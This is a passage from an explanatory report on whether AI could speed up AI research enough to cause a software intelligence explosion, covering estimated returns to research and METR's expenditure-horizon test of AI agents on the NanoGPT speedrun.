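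They take r to be about 1, because efficiency and research input have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and assume that efficiency has the same effect as compute. One extra point on the index would then have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

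Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current effect from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points over about the same period, which implies a productivity gain of roughly 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over a period that began when AI coding tools were much less useful, so the latest models could have a larger effect.

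Scale dependence also matters here, because each point would have to raise research effort by about 20% instead of 15% if Davidson's invented 24% correction applied.

Tadepalli separates the efficiency of automated researchers from the share of research tasks they can do. Automated researchers use inference compute, so he relies mainly on estimates of how fast the inference compute needed for a fixed test score has fallen. Combining these with training estimates gives an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year and an r for efficiency of 1.07. But developers can often reduce inference compute by training a model for longer, so part of this gain may have depended on growing training runs.

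He uses METR's time horizon to estimate the share of tasks AI can do. Compute would be fixed in an explosion, so he counts only 46% of the horizon's growth, the part an earlier study attributes to better algorithms. He assumes AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and the corresponding return is 3.45, well above 1.

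An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. Otherwise, either a fixed supply of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks because efficiency isn't improving, or human researchers slow down the rest of the work because there is no progress on the remaining tasks. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, the bottlenecks that worry Epoch AI most.

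The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

Faster software progress might still not speed up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at tasks whose answers computers can check, such as optimizing algorithms, writing code and solving math problems, but improves more slowly at other work. Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose two necessary steps in training each take 50 days, and AI can speed up only one. Even if that step became instantaneous, training would still take 50 days, so efficiency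 could only double. A compute-adjusted series could therefore rise steeply for a while without a comparable change in what most people can do with AI.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which prices both compute and labor in dollars. It is the budget at which an agent improves something by as much as human experts would with the same money. The agent gives better value below that budget, and the humans do above it. The agent's costs include its own inference compute and the compute for its experiments, so an agent that succeeds only by running a huge number of tests is charged for all of them.

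METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes by April 2026. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who remembered spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind other records. From both sources, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

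Six AI models then worked alone on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 and access to 32 graphics processors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that remained when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labor would have bought a cut of about 4%. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

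These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost could be well above $2,500, because METR interviewed only two people and its estimates leave out most of the research behind ideas contestants borrowed from published papers. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs, partly because the setup gave them constant access to so many processors. A cheaper setup would probably not have changed the horizons much, since the agents were finding little more by the end.

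The contest's maintainer judged that only 50 to 60% of the two best agents' improvement was worth adopting. Some of the agents' changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. On the other hand, agents had already contributed to the record these two started from, so some easy improvements were gone.

The test also covers only agents working alone, and people and agents might do better together than either would separately. NanoGPT is far smaller than a frontier model. A team at a leading company would also have to test whether its improvements still worked at larger scale, which could cost millions of dollars.

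Cunningham and colleagues take the results as a sign that the feedback from AI agents to AI research was still weak. Spending more on an agent brought rapidly diminishing returns, as if it had found the easy improvements and could not make the harder ones.

Human results give more reason to expect progress without extra compute. Between January 2025 and April 2026, contestants using mostly original ideas cut training time by 57% on the same eight processors, and the cost of each further 1% hardly rose. METR doubts that this would continue over a wider range. Some of the gain also came from engineering that made better use of the processors, and such gains run out once a company is using most of their capacity.

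The agents in the July test are no longer the best available. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Owen (2026) still answers "not yet" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test. Repeating the NanoGPT runs with the latest models, on a record they had not seen in training, would show whether agents now give better value than human experts at larger budgets.
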